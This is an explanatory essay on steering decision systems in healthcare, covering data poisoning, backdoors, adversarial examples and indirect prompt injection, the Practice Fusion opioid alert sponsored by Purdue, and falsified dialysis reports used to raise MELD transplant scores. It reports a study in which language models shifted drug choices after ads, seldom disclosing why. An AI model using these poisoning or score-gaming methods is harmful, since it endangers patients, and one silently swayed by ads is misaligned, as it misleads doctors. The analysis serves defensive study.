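# Manipulating AI decision systems through poisoned training data and probing, with cases from healthcare

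## How a decision system can be steered, and who gains from it

Hospitals, insurers and government agencies use software to decide, or help people decide, which patients get a treatment, which claims an insurer pays and what warnings a doctor sees when prescribing. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and some uses machine-learning models that derive rules from past cases. Either way, someone other than the software's owner usually stands to gain or lose from the decision, and may find it easier to influence the software than to change the facts of the case.

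Research on attacks against learned models is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Healthcare has an older line of related research. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) notes that for three decades economists have studied how doctors and hospitals respond to payment rules. Much of what they found is doctors and hospitals manipulating those rules in similar ways.

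### Learning a decision from past cases

Developers train most models that make yes-or-no decisions by supervised learning. They collect past cases, each labeled with the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to minimize its errors on those cases. They then deploy the model on new cases that have no label.

The example from here on is an invented clinic that offers an operation to patients who are fit enough to benefit. It gives each applicant a fitness score from 0 to 100. Its records hold 100 applicants its doctors approved, with a mean score of 80, and 100 they refused, with a mean of 40. The clinic's model learns a single number, a threshold midway between the two means, which is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60. New applicants pass if they score 60 or more, so one with 55 does not pass.

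Real models learn far more than one number, and their rules are harder to work out, but they depend on their training records in the same way.

### Four places to act

The applicant at 55 could end up on the favorable side of the cutoff in four ways, only one of which requires changing the application.

**The training data.** Suppose someone adds 25 false records to the approved group, each with a score of 20. The approved mean falls to (100 × 80 + 25 × 20) / 125 = 68, and when the clinic retrains its model, the threshold drops to (68 + 40) / 2 = 54. The applicant who scored 55 now passes. This is data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. The poisoner doesn't need access to the model's code. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues,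 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, records clerks, data analysts and research coordinators among the people whose ordinary jobs let them add to the data that medical models learn from.

The false records in the example make up a ninth of the training set, which is a large share. If each pile had held 10,000 genuine records, the same 25 would have moved the threshold by less than a tenth of a point. Experimenters have had to test whether a large training set protects a large language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text, as in chatbots) in the same way. A model with many learned numbers can also contain a backdoor, which the clinic's threshold is too simple to hold. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.

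**The rules.** People can also steer decision software by influencing its rules directly. A hospital's clinical decision support software gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. It may rest on a treatment guideline, which is a published, evidence-based recommendation on how to treat a condition. People choose the guideline and write the alerts. In the invented clinic, a firm that earns money on every operation might pay for a rule that patients referred through its own programme pass at 50. The applicant at 55 would then get in with a referral, without anyone tampering with the training records. This method requires no technical skill, only a part in writing the rules. A drug company's marketers had such a part when they helped to design an opioid alert for doctors' record software. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no entry for this method because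 it covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

One way to steer a decision is to change the input about a single case. The applicant can overstate some answers on the fitness questionnaire and score 60. An input altered so that a model gives a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. If the input is an image, the change may be too small for a person to notice. The person who makes the change may fully understand the model's internal workings, or may have only black-box access, which means seeing its outputs but not its internal workings. Black-box access is often enough, because an outsider can find a threshold by probing, which means giving the system varied inputs and studying its outputs to learn how it decides.

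In retrieval, software looks up documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Suppose the clinic's software checks a public table for the number of points to deduct for each chronic illness. Someone edits the table to deduct five fewer points for the applicant's illness, which raises the applicant's score from 55 to 60 without any change to the form or the training records. When a language model reads the document, the planted text can contain instructions as well as false facts. Vassilev and colleagues list planting such instructions as indirect prompt injection.

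The four methods differ in how many decisions they affect, and so in who would use them. A false questionnaire helps one applicant, while a poisoned threshold of 54 lets in everyone from 54 to 59, most of whom the poisoner doesn't know. The threshold stays at 54 until somebody retrains the model on clean records. Poisoning and rule-writing therefore suit a party with an interest in thousands of decisions, such as a manufacturer, while a patient with one application will nearly always manipulate the input.

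### When altering the input pays

People will alter an input when the gain outweighs the money, effort or risk involved. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) built a theory on that observation in *Strategic Classification*, which gave the field its name. In their opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to count those books when it admits pupils. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books to improve their child's chances.

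"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into accepted and rejected. Contestant sees the rule and may change the input, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants its decisions to be right about the input before the change. Contestant's best play is to do nothing if the input is already accepted. Otherwise, Contestant should find the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance and make it only if it costs strictly less than acceptance is worth.

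Suppose the clinic publishes a threshold of 60, approval is worth 10 to an applicant, and each extra point on the score costs 1. An applicant at 55 needs 5 more points and comes out 5 ahead. An applicant at 51 needs 9 and still gains 1. An applicant at 50 would gain nothing, and by the convention of Hardt and colleagues, an indifferent applicant does not change their score. The clinic's effective threshold is therefore just above 50.

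Hardt and colleagues think keeping the threshold secret is a weak defence, since information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes. The remedy in their theory is to expect gaming and allow for it. If the clinic raises its threshold to 70, an applicant at 55 would need 15 extra points for a benefit worth 10, and gives up. An applicant at 61 needs only 9 and goes ahead. The people who pass are again those whose true scores are above 60 (an applicant at exactly 60 would break even and drops out), so the clinic regains its accuracy.

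Finding such a rule is easy in the example because the cost of a change is an amount set by the new score minus an amount set by the old one. Hardt and colleagues call costs of roughly this form separable and give an efficient learning method for them that gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. They also prove that for costs in general, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method is fast enough on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time method can find even local optima, which are rules that no small adjustment would improve, unless two complexity classes that specialists believe to be different are the same.

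A bigger objection is that the change burdens patients who deserve a yes. A fit patient with a score of 65 used to be accepted but must now gain five points. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the minimum cost that a deserving person must bear, on average, to get a yes. For four deserving applicants with scores of 62, 66, 75 and 90, the burden is zero when the threshold is 60. At 70, the first must gain 8 points and the second 4, so the average is 3 points.

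Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general, under the mild assumption that a better score always takes more work to reach. Once people are gaming their scores, any threshold that is more accurate for the institution than the ordinary one also raises the social burden. Institutions can choose a threshold in between, though the proof doesn't establish which one a clinic should prefer. A threshold of 65 would lower the burden on the four applicants to 0.75, but it would also admit some people with true scores from 56 to 59.

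The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose each point costs a poorer applicant 2, because coaching or time off work is more expensive for them. An applicant with a true score of 64 would need 6 more points, at a cost of 12, to get an operation worth 10. They therefore forgo an operation that they could have had under the old threshold without raising their score. Milli and colleagues find that disadvantaged groups can carry a disproportionate share of the burden, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. They also concede that real people are unlikely to play the best response the theory assumes. This weakens the case for the remedy, and I would add that scrupulous patients are the obvious example. A patient with a 65 who fills in the form truthfully fails at a threshold of 70, while a neighbour with a 61 who exaggerates passes.

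### Gaming and improvement

Gaming a decision system means changing what it measures without changing the underlying fact that the measurement is meant to capture. An applicant who exercises for two months and raises a score from 55 to 60 has also responded to the threshold, but the improvement is real and the clinic should welcome it. The model receives the same 60 whether the applicant improved or gamed the measurement.

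Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, treat the distinction between gaming and improvement as a question about causes. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, applicants will increase their contributions without getting better at the job. The company's data on past applicants can look the same in both cases, and Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement requires solving a problem of causal inference. Dropping every feature that is only a sign of quality doesn't avoid this problem, because a rule based only on such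 a sign can still encourage improvement if people find it easier to change the cause and the sign together than to fake the sign alone.

Some researchers doubt that features can always be sorted into "causal" and "gameable". *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often act on something the system never observes, and that the same visible change can come from a real cause in one person and an irrelevant one in another. For example, a higher fitness score may reflect training or a good night's sleep before the test.

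Whether people improve honestly or cheat also depends on the chance of getting caught. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the theory. In its model, a person compares the effort of honest improvement with the effort of faking plus an expected loss, which is the probability of detection times the loss if detected. Suppose that the clinic's applicant needs 8 units of effort to earn five points through exercise and 5 units to fake them, and that an applicant caught cheating loses the approval (worth 10 units) and a further 10 in penalties. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is 1, faking totals 6, and the applicant fakes. At 20%, the expected loss is 4, faking totals 9, and the same applicant exercises instead. The result is theoretical, with no field data behind it, but it explains how two identical populations could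 cheat in one setting and improve in another.

The word "gaming" implies blame, usually from the operator's point of view. Miller and colleagues make this point and cite work that treats gaming as a way for people to exert some control over the rules that govern them, which may be legitimate. This matters in medicine, where the person altering the input is sometimes a doctor trying to get a patient treated.

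### Who gains in healthcare

Samuel Finlayson, a researcher at Harvard and MIT, told Axios for *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that trouble is possible wherever the person who sends in the data wants something different from the owner of the system that analyses it. Such conflicts of interest are common in American healthcare, where large sums are at stake. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) put US health spending at about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and cite an estimate of medical fraud as high as $272 billion for 2011.

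**Drug makers** want approvals and prescriptions. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study that put the median revenue of a cancer drug as high as $1.67 billion four years after approval. They imagine a trial sponsor that imperceptibly alters tumour scans so that an algorithm reports a response to the drug. A company with a product already on sale would care more about what doctors' software and chatbots recommend. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* names pharmaceutical companies first among those who could exploit its methods, and the manipulated models in its experiments recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. It also notes that a language model can give a plausible reason for a wrong recommendation, which makes the error hard for a non-specialist to see.

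**Hospitals and doctors' practices** earn more from extra procedures if an insurer pays per procedure, and from more serious diagnoses if it pays by diagnosis. Upcoding means seeking higher payment by recording a more serious diagnosis or a costlier service than the facts support. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this is arguably already an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms.

**Insurers** can gain from making patients look either healthier or sicker. As payers, they want fewer and cheaper treatments, and one way to limit them is prior authorization, which requires the insurer's approval before it pays for a treatment. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that adds noise to mildly positive eye scans to avoid paying for surgery. But in Medicare Advantage, the programme in which the US government pays private insurers to cover older and disabled people, insurers file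 the claims and receive more money for sicker members. They pay contractors to search patients' charts for further diagnoses that can raise these payments. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection by the programme's official advisers that upcoding there would cost the government $40 billion in 2025.

**Clinicians acting for a patient** may steer a system for the patient's benefit rather than their own. Finlayson told Axios that doctors sometimes avoid billing for a procedure because they know the patient would face a huge bill. The same motive can lead a doctor to describe a case in the words most likely to win approval, or to make a patient appear sicker in a system that ranks by urgency.

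**Patients** want the treatment, the place on the list or the benefit payment. They have the most at stake in a single decision, but apart from their own input, they have less access to the system than anyone else.

**Protesters and saboteurs** want a system to fail, or to give different answers on a subject they care about, such as vaccines. An investigator can learn little about them by following money. Abtahi and colleagues list five possible motives for poisoning medical data, and two of them fit this group: sabotage of an institution and ideological hostility to particular groups of patients. The other three are deliberate harm to patients, damage to a competitor and personal gain.

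Having a motive to manipulate these systems doesn't show that anyone has done so, and Abtahi and colleagues label their own scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents. Matthew Lungren, a radiologist at Stanford, told Axios that the imaging scenarios were a bit far-fetched: "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly." One of Finlayson's own examples somewhat supports him. A Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than three thousand unnecessary procedures, without needing an adversarial example. Lungren's objection is somewhat weaker if insurers use algorithms to block the easier methods, as Finlayson expects.

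The known cases divide in a similar way, into real events and experiments. Investigators, courts and auditors have documented the drug company's part in the opioid alert, the falsified records on transplant waiting lists and the inflation of billing codes. The people responsible had ordinary access and ordinary motives. In experiments, under conditions they chose, researchers attacked medical image classifiers, planted medical misinformation in a language model's training data, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise such a model, and gave altered guidelines to clinical AI agents. The cases of false material in chatbot answers come partly from researchers' tests and partly from commercial practice.

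## An opioid alert designed with a drug company's marketers

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its electronic health record software for free, and tens of thousands of health professionals used it. The company earned part of its income from drug makers, who paid it to build alerts into the software. An alert appeared when a patient's record met certain conditions and might suggest a test, an assessment or a document to complete.

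In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted taking money from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase prescriptions of that company's drugs. The admissions are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion agreed not to contest in court. The statement calls the drug maker "Pharma Co. X". The department later identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, in *United States of America v. Purdue Pharma L.P*, which charged Purdue with its own part in the scheme.

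### What Purdue paid for

Purdue's three opioid brands were all extended-release drugs, which act over a longer period than immediate-release opioids. The leading brand's approved label reserved it for pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock treatment when alternatives were inadequate. Immediate-release opioids were less dangerous and, for Purdue, less profitable.

When Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013, they considered an alert to help doctors screen patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015, a Practice Fusion salesperson was telling colleagues that the average OxyContin dose was falling because doctors had become hesitant, and that Purdue was considering pain assessments at every visit. That month, Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients taking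 immediate-release opioids.

In April its staff forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 extra patients and between $8,458,232 and $11,277,643 in added opioid revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. Those figures imply revenue of $3,000 to $4,100 per extra patient and a cost of about $1.45 million, about 50% more than Purdue eventually paid. The director who handled the account told colleagues to leave the calculation out of the written proposal and talk the client through it instead.

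In their own forecasts, Purdue's marketers first expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids and a return of 2 to 1 on about $1 million. They later lowered the expected return to 1.31 to 1. At 2 to 1, each switch would have brought in only about $90, so the two companies can't have been working from the same assumptions. The forecasts are strong evidence of motive, but we can learn very little from them about the alert's actual effects.

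The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for a retrospective analysis, a total of $959,700. The money came in equal shares from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands. In the contract, both companies promised to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage the use of any Purdue product. But Practice Fusion's notes on the first design call defined success as more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, with the word "appropriately" in capitals.

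The proposal also included a study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project. After presenting it to Purdue, a Practice Fusion employee wrote that the product managers had no interest in a study and that for them "this was all about marketing".

### Three alerts and a menu

Purdue's marketers helped decide how the alert worked. In January 2016 the company's director of eMarketing, who was not a physician, asked for a box for doctors to tick when they had started an extended-release opioid. The director expected the box to make prescribers think again about changing the treatment. Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the next draft as a treatment option, and its chief medical officer, who had no experience prescribing them, approved the change. Purdue's marketers also influenced the choice of pain questionnaire and the definition of chronic pain.

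The finished product went live on July 6, 2016. It consisted of three alerts, each with its own condition:

1. The first alert encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. The second suggested the Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire on how bad the pain is and how it affects the patient. It appeared if the patient had two or more scores of at least 4 in the previous three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain.
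3. The third called for a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported a score of at least 4 twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

To fill in the plan, the doctor opened a drop-down menu with nine entries in alphabetical order. The entries were supplementary drugs (such as muscle relaxants), biofeedback, nerve stimulation, non-opioid painkillers, non-drug treatments (such as physical therapy), opioid therapy, "pain resolved", referral to a specialist, and surgery. The opioid entry covered both short-acting and extended-release drugs.

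A patient might report a pain score of 5 for a sprained ankle in May and 4 for a sore shoulder in July. Neither pain is chronic, but the two scores are enough to trigger the second and third alerts. The doctor then opens a menu that lists extended-release opioids alongside physical therapy, with no guidance on which patients each option suits.

### What the guideline recommended

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its guideline on opioids for chronic pain in mid-March 2016, almost four months before the alert went live. Employees of both companies working on the alert read the guideline. The finished alert departed from it at nearly every point that would have limited sales of Purdue's drugs.

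| CDC guideline, 2016 | The pain alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer non-drug and non-opioid treatment for chronic pain | Opioids appeared in the same list as these treatments, with no order of preference |
| Start opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs | One menu entry covered immediate-release and extended-release drugs |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Two scores of 4 out of 10 were enough to bring up the menu |
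| Consider extended-release opioids only after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | The menu offered them for patients who had never taken an opioid |

The alert also departed from the drug's label because it didn't account for whether other treatments had failed or whether the doctor had experience with strong opioids. It didn't even match the quality measure attached to the contract. That measure required a follow-up plan whenever an assessment found pain, while the alert prompted for one only if the pain was chronic or had reached the threshold more than once.

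Much of the menu came from a 2016 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Purdue's staff asked Practice Fusion to add opioids to the menu. The article warned that it was not meant as instruction for treating chronic pain. It listed extended-release drugs, high doses and a history of substance abuse among the risk factors for overdose or addiction, and it recommended precautions such as screening questionnaires and checks of prescription databases. The companies used the list of treatments but left out the precautions, including the kind of screening they had discussed in 2013.

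In April 2016 one of Purdue's own doctors objected in writing that the alert could increase the use of extended-release opioids and that Purdue couldn't look as if it was directing treatment. By June the company had changed its plan for analysing the results so that it would no longer measure switches to extended-release drugs or the rise in Purdue prescriptions. The doctor wrote of feeling "far more comfortable", and the alerts went live unchanged. That December, a Purdue lawyer also expressed reservations and considered pausing the programme, but it continued.

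### Evidence that prescribing changed

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 providers. Practice Fusion presented these figures at Purdue's headquarters in December and reported a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The alerts ran until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times in all.

According to the Statement of Facts, providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The prosecutors in Purdue's case inferred tens of thousands of additional prescriptions from this difference.

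That comparison can't show how many prescriptions the alert caused, because doctors with more pain patients received more alerts. If two doctors each have 500 patients and prescribe an extended-release opioid to one in ten of those with chronic pain, a doctor with 50 such patients writes 5 prescriptions and a doctor with 10 writes 1. The first doctor also gets far more alerts. Doctors who get more alerts would therefore prescribe the opioid to a larger share of all their patients, even if nobody read the alerts.

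Measuring the alert's effect requires estimating what the same doctors would have prescribed without it. A comparison between doctors who received the alert and doctors who didn't would be much stronger evidence if the companies had chosen the recipients at random. An internal Purdue document from October 2016 mentions a test group and a control group, but the charging document doesn't describe how the companies formed them.

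The two companies later presented a poster at a public symposium showing that the share of care plans that included opioid therapy fell from 33.1% to 20.2%, which seems to suggest that the alert reduced opioid treatment. But the alert also led doctors to record thousands more care plans a month, so the number of plans with opioids could still have risen. For example, 33.1% of 1,000 plans is 331, while 20.2% of 2,000 is 404. The poster included no analysis of actual prescriptions and didn't mention that marketing budgets had paid for the alert.

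*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025), a working paper by two business school researchers, gives a more careful estimate. Li and Zhou followed about 57,000 physicians in the US Medicare programme, 5,401 of whom had adopted Practice Fusion through a federal incentive scheme that began in 2011, years before the alert existed. The others worked in the same areas and specialties but used other software. The table shows the average number of claims per physician per year for long-acting opioids, a group that includes Purdue's drugs.

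| Period | Practice Fusion users | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert introduced | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert withdrawn | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed fewer opioids over time as regulators and public opinion turned against the drugs. Li and Zhou compared the two declines, a method called difference-in-differences, because a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the alert reduced prescribing. From the first period to the second, claims fell by 2.5 in the Practice Fusion group and by 3.6 in the other group, a difference of 1.1. After adjusting for differences between physicians, areas and patients, they estimate that the alert added about 0.8 claims per physician per year, or 5.9%.

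The method assumes that opioid claims in the two groups would have declined in parallel without the alert. That could be wrong if, for example, doctors who choose free software work in small practices that are slower to change their habits. Li and Zhou found no significant difference in trend before 2016, and no significant change in claims for short-acting opioids, which the alert was not meant to promote. Both findings support the assumption. The estimated effect remains significant at the usual 5% level if the groups would have diverged without the alert by up to three-quarters as much as in the biggest year-to-year divergence before it. If the two divergences are equally large, the effect is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence for an effect is good but not overwhelming. The effect on a typical doctor was small, but it matters because so many doctors used the software.

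The gap persisted after Practice Fusion removed the alert. In 2019–2021, the group of former users had 11.6% more long-acting opioid claims than expected from the comparison. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit rather than to addicted patients returning, because the number of patients receiving the drugs had risen while the average supply per patient had not changed significantly. The effect also appeared among doctors who had moved to another city, where most of their patients would have been new. State limits on opioid prescribing did little to reduce the effect, but it was smaller in states where the public had paid more attention to the Practice Fusion settlement.

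Practice Fusion also compared how patients fared on different treatments. Only 39.17% of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment in the analysis. Among patients with chronic pain, the share was 40.41%, the second lowest. Doctors may have given these drugs to the patients whose pain was hardest to treat, so the result doesn't prove that the drugs worked less well. But Practice Fusion presented it to Purdue in December 2016, and the two companies kept the alert running for more than two years without changing the menu.

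### Kickbacks and penalties

The main law in the case was the Anti-Kickback Statute of 1972. As quoted by Prictor (2022) in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, the statute makes it a felony to knowingly and willfully solicit or receive payment in return for recommending or arranging an order that a federal health programme will pay for, even in part. Because the offence depends on the payment and its purpose, prosecutors didn't have to show that the alert changed any doctor's decision. This helps to explain why the court documents contain a lot about intent but little about the alert's effect.

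Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The criminal part was a fine of $25,398,300 and the forfeiture of nearly $1 million, roughly what Purdue had paid for the alert. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies but deferred prosecution on conditions including that an independent organisation review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion uses it, and that the company publish documents about its conduct. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to a collection of more than 400 of these documents.

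The remaining $118.6 million or so went to settle civil claims. The government alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen other deals with drug companies for alerts intended to raise sales. It also alleged that the company had obtained federal certification for its software by concealing missing features, which led doctors to claim incentive payments they weren't entitled to. Apart from the conduct that Practice Fusion admitted in the criminal case, these claims remain allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

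The charges against Purdue went well beyond the alert. Prosecutors accused it of misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration about suspicious prescribers, paying doctors speaking fees as kickbacks, and paying Practice Fusion. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2020. Prictor puts its total fines for all this conduct in the billions of dollars.

*Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* lists six software vendors that settled with the government for a combined $379.8 million. Only one settlement concerned opioid prescribing. Because the list includes only cases that investigators found, it can't establish how common such arrangements are. Prictor notes that it is unclear how the opioid case came to light. A doctor using the software would have had little chance of spotting the arrangement, because the alert didn't mention any Purdue brand and looked like ordinary medical advice.

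### From written rules to trained models

The pain alert was not a machine-learning model. People wrote its conditions and its menu by hand, and Purdue bought a place among them.

A sponsor could seek a similar role in developing a trained model. Someone has to decide what outcome the model should predict, which past cases count as correctly treated and which treatments it may recommend. Purdue's marketers influenced similar choices when they worked on the definition of chronic pain and the treatment menu. A sponsor could also influence which results the developers measure, as Purdue did when it changed its analysis plan.

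The alert could also affect a model trained on the prescriptions of Practice Fusion's users, because the model would learn from decisions the alert had influenced. On Li and Zhou's estimates, this would apply even to records from after 2019. It wouldn't be data poisoning in the strict sense, because Purdue was trying to change doctors' decisions, not a future model. There is no documented case of the alert affecting a model this way, but removing every false record from the data would not remove its influence, since the prescriptions were real.

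A trained model would be harder to inspect, however. Investigators could compare the alert's written conditions with the CDC guideline and list the differences. A rule such as "offer extended-release opioids at a score of 4" would not be written out anywhere in a model made of millions of learned numbers, so a reviewer would have to run many invented patients through it and look for recommendations that depart from the guideline. Disclosure rules for decision support can help by revealing who paid for a tool, but its recommendations still have to be tested.

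### Advertising in AI tools for doctors

In April 2014, a colleague at Practice Fusion warned the salesperson on the Purdue account in an internal email that sponsoring clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not. Some newer AI tools for doctors rely on that distinction between selling advertising and selling influence over the advice.

OpenEvidence, a company founded in 2022, runs an AI search service that answers doctors' clinical questions from medical journals and guidelines. Like Practice Fusion's software, it is free to doctors and earns money from drug companies. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, during almost 27 million clinical encounters, according to an NBC News report relayed by SoylentNews. Its advertisements are often for drugs and medical devices. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, which draws on the *Financial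 Times*, puts the company's expected 2026 advertising revenue at $400 million to $500 million.

In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) claims an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers. It says that the two systems are fully unconnected, that advertisements will be clearly marked, and that advertisers will never be able to influence an answer. The company cites no outside audit to support these assurances. The policy permits contextual advertising, and the company reserves the right to change its terms at any time.

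OpenEvidence's similar source of income is not evidence of similar conduct. Purdue paid to shape the recommendation itself, whereas OpenEvidence says its advertisers buy only advertising. Avvenire's opinion column *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) acknowledges that nobody claims the advertisements determine which treatments the tool recommends, but raises the concern that a tool's source of income sooner or later affects its priorities.

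In a Viewpoint article summarised in *AI-powered CDS in medicine*, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello point out that an advertisement can influence the doctor who reads it even if the answers are independent. They worry most about advertisements that appear next to a related clinical question, and call for strict limits on targeting by question. They also acknowledge that advertising gives doctors access even if their institutions don't pay for a subscription.

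The makers of general chatbots have been more cautious about health. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from answers and does not allow them near health topics.

An experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai suggests why the separation matters. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 12 language models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same clinical cases with and without a labeled drug advertisement just before each case. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 48% with it. Only 30% of the answers mentioned the advertisement as a reason. Inc. Russia reports that in an earlier version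 of the study, the average shift ranged from about 2 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 29.8 for Google's.

The advertisements mostly changed the choice between acceptable treatments. They generally did not sway the models when the advertised product was clinically inferior or lacked good evidence, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*. The researchers did not examine real prescriptions. Purdue's alert went further by offering extended-release opioids to patients for whom the guideline advised against them. But even a shift between acceptable drugs can be worth a great deal to a manufacturer, and a reviewer who checks each answer against a guideline won't find anything wrong.

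The experiment put the advertisement into the text the model read, which OpenEvidence says its design rules out. Omar's team did not test the advertising systems of commercial chatbots. They suggest developers run the same cases with and without advertisements and compare the answers. If a company keeps advertisements as separate from answers as it claims, the two sets of answers should differ no more than answers to the same question asked twice.

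## Falsified records and chosen treatments on transplant waiting lists

Purdue paid almost a million dollars to help write the pain alert's rules. Doctors who want a liver or a heart for a patient can't buy a role in writing the transplant rules, but they supply the data that determine each patient's place in the queue. Because transplant authorities publish the rules, doctors can also work out in advance how a given entry will affect that place, without needing to probe the system.

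### A score made from three blood tests

Many countries allocate livers by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, a score that predicts how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. It uses three blood values. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, the INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. *Comparison of Mortality Prediction Between the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease-3.0 (MELD-3.0)* gives the original formula:

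MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and a creatinine value above 4 counts as 4. Scores run from 6 to 40. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2017), puts the risk of death within three months at 1% for a score of 6 and 98% for a score of 40.

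For a patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.0, the three terms are 4.15, 4.54 and 0. Adding the constant gives 15.12, which rounds to a score of 15.

Dialysis lowers creatinine as it cleans the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a normal reading. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains that the formula therefore replaces the reading with 4.0 if the patient had at least two dialysis sessions in the previous week, or 24 hours of continuous dialysis. For the patient above, this raises the creatinine term from 0 to 13.27 and the score from 15 to 28.

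A false report of two dialysis sessions can therefore add 13 points without anyone tampering with a blood sample. The gain is largest for patients with healthy kidneys and falls to 6.6 points at a true creatinine of 2.0 and to zero at 4.0.

Even 28 points would often have been too few in Germany, where the mean score for livers allocated in the standard way was 34 in September 2010, according to *Experience Since MELD Implementation*. But the same false report raises a patient with a bilirubin of 6, an INR of 2.0 and a creatinine of 1.0 from a true score of 21 to 34.

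Researchers developed MELD to predict deaths after a shunt procedure for liver patients, and it was first used to allocate transplants in 2002, according to *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems*. Germany adopted it in 2006, replacing a system that relied more on clinical assessment. The US added blood sodium to its formula in January 2016 and switched in 2023 to MELD 3.0, which also includes sex and albumin, a blood protein. Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs for Germany and seven other European countries, still used the original formula in early 2024, including the rule that sets creatinine to 4.0. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* describes that version.

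### False dialysis at Göttingen and elsewhere

The German inquiry began with an anonymous phone call to the country's organ donation office. The caller asked whether one could buy organs at the university hospital in Göttingen, according to The Local. The scandal became public in the summer of 2012. *Transplant trouble* (Schmidt, 2013) reports that prosecutors accused the former head of the hospital's transplant department of changing the data in at least 25 patients' files.

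The BGH judgment describes six cases from 2010 and 2011 in detail. In each, the surgeon had the hospital tell Eurotransplant that a patient had undergone two dialysis sessions that never took place. The patient moved up the list and received a liver. The courts found no evidence that anyone had paid the surgeon improperly, and they accepted that he was trying to save people who might otherwise have died soon.

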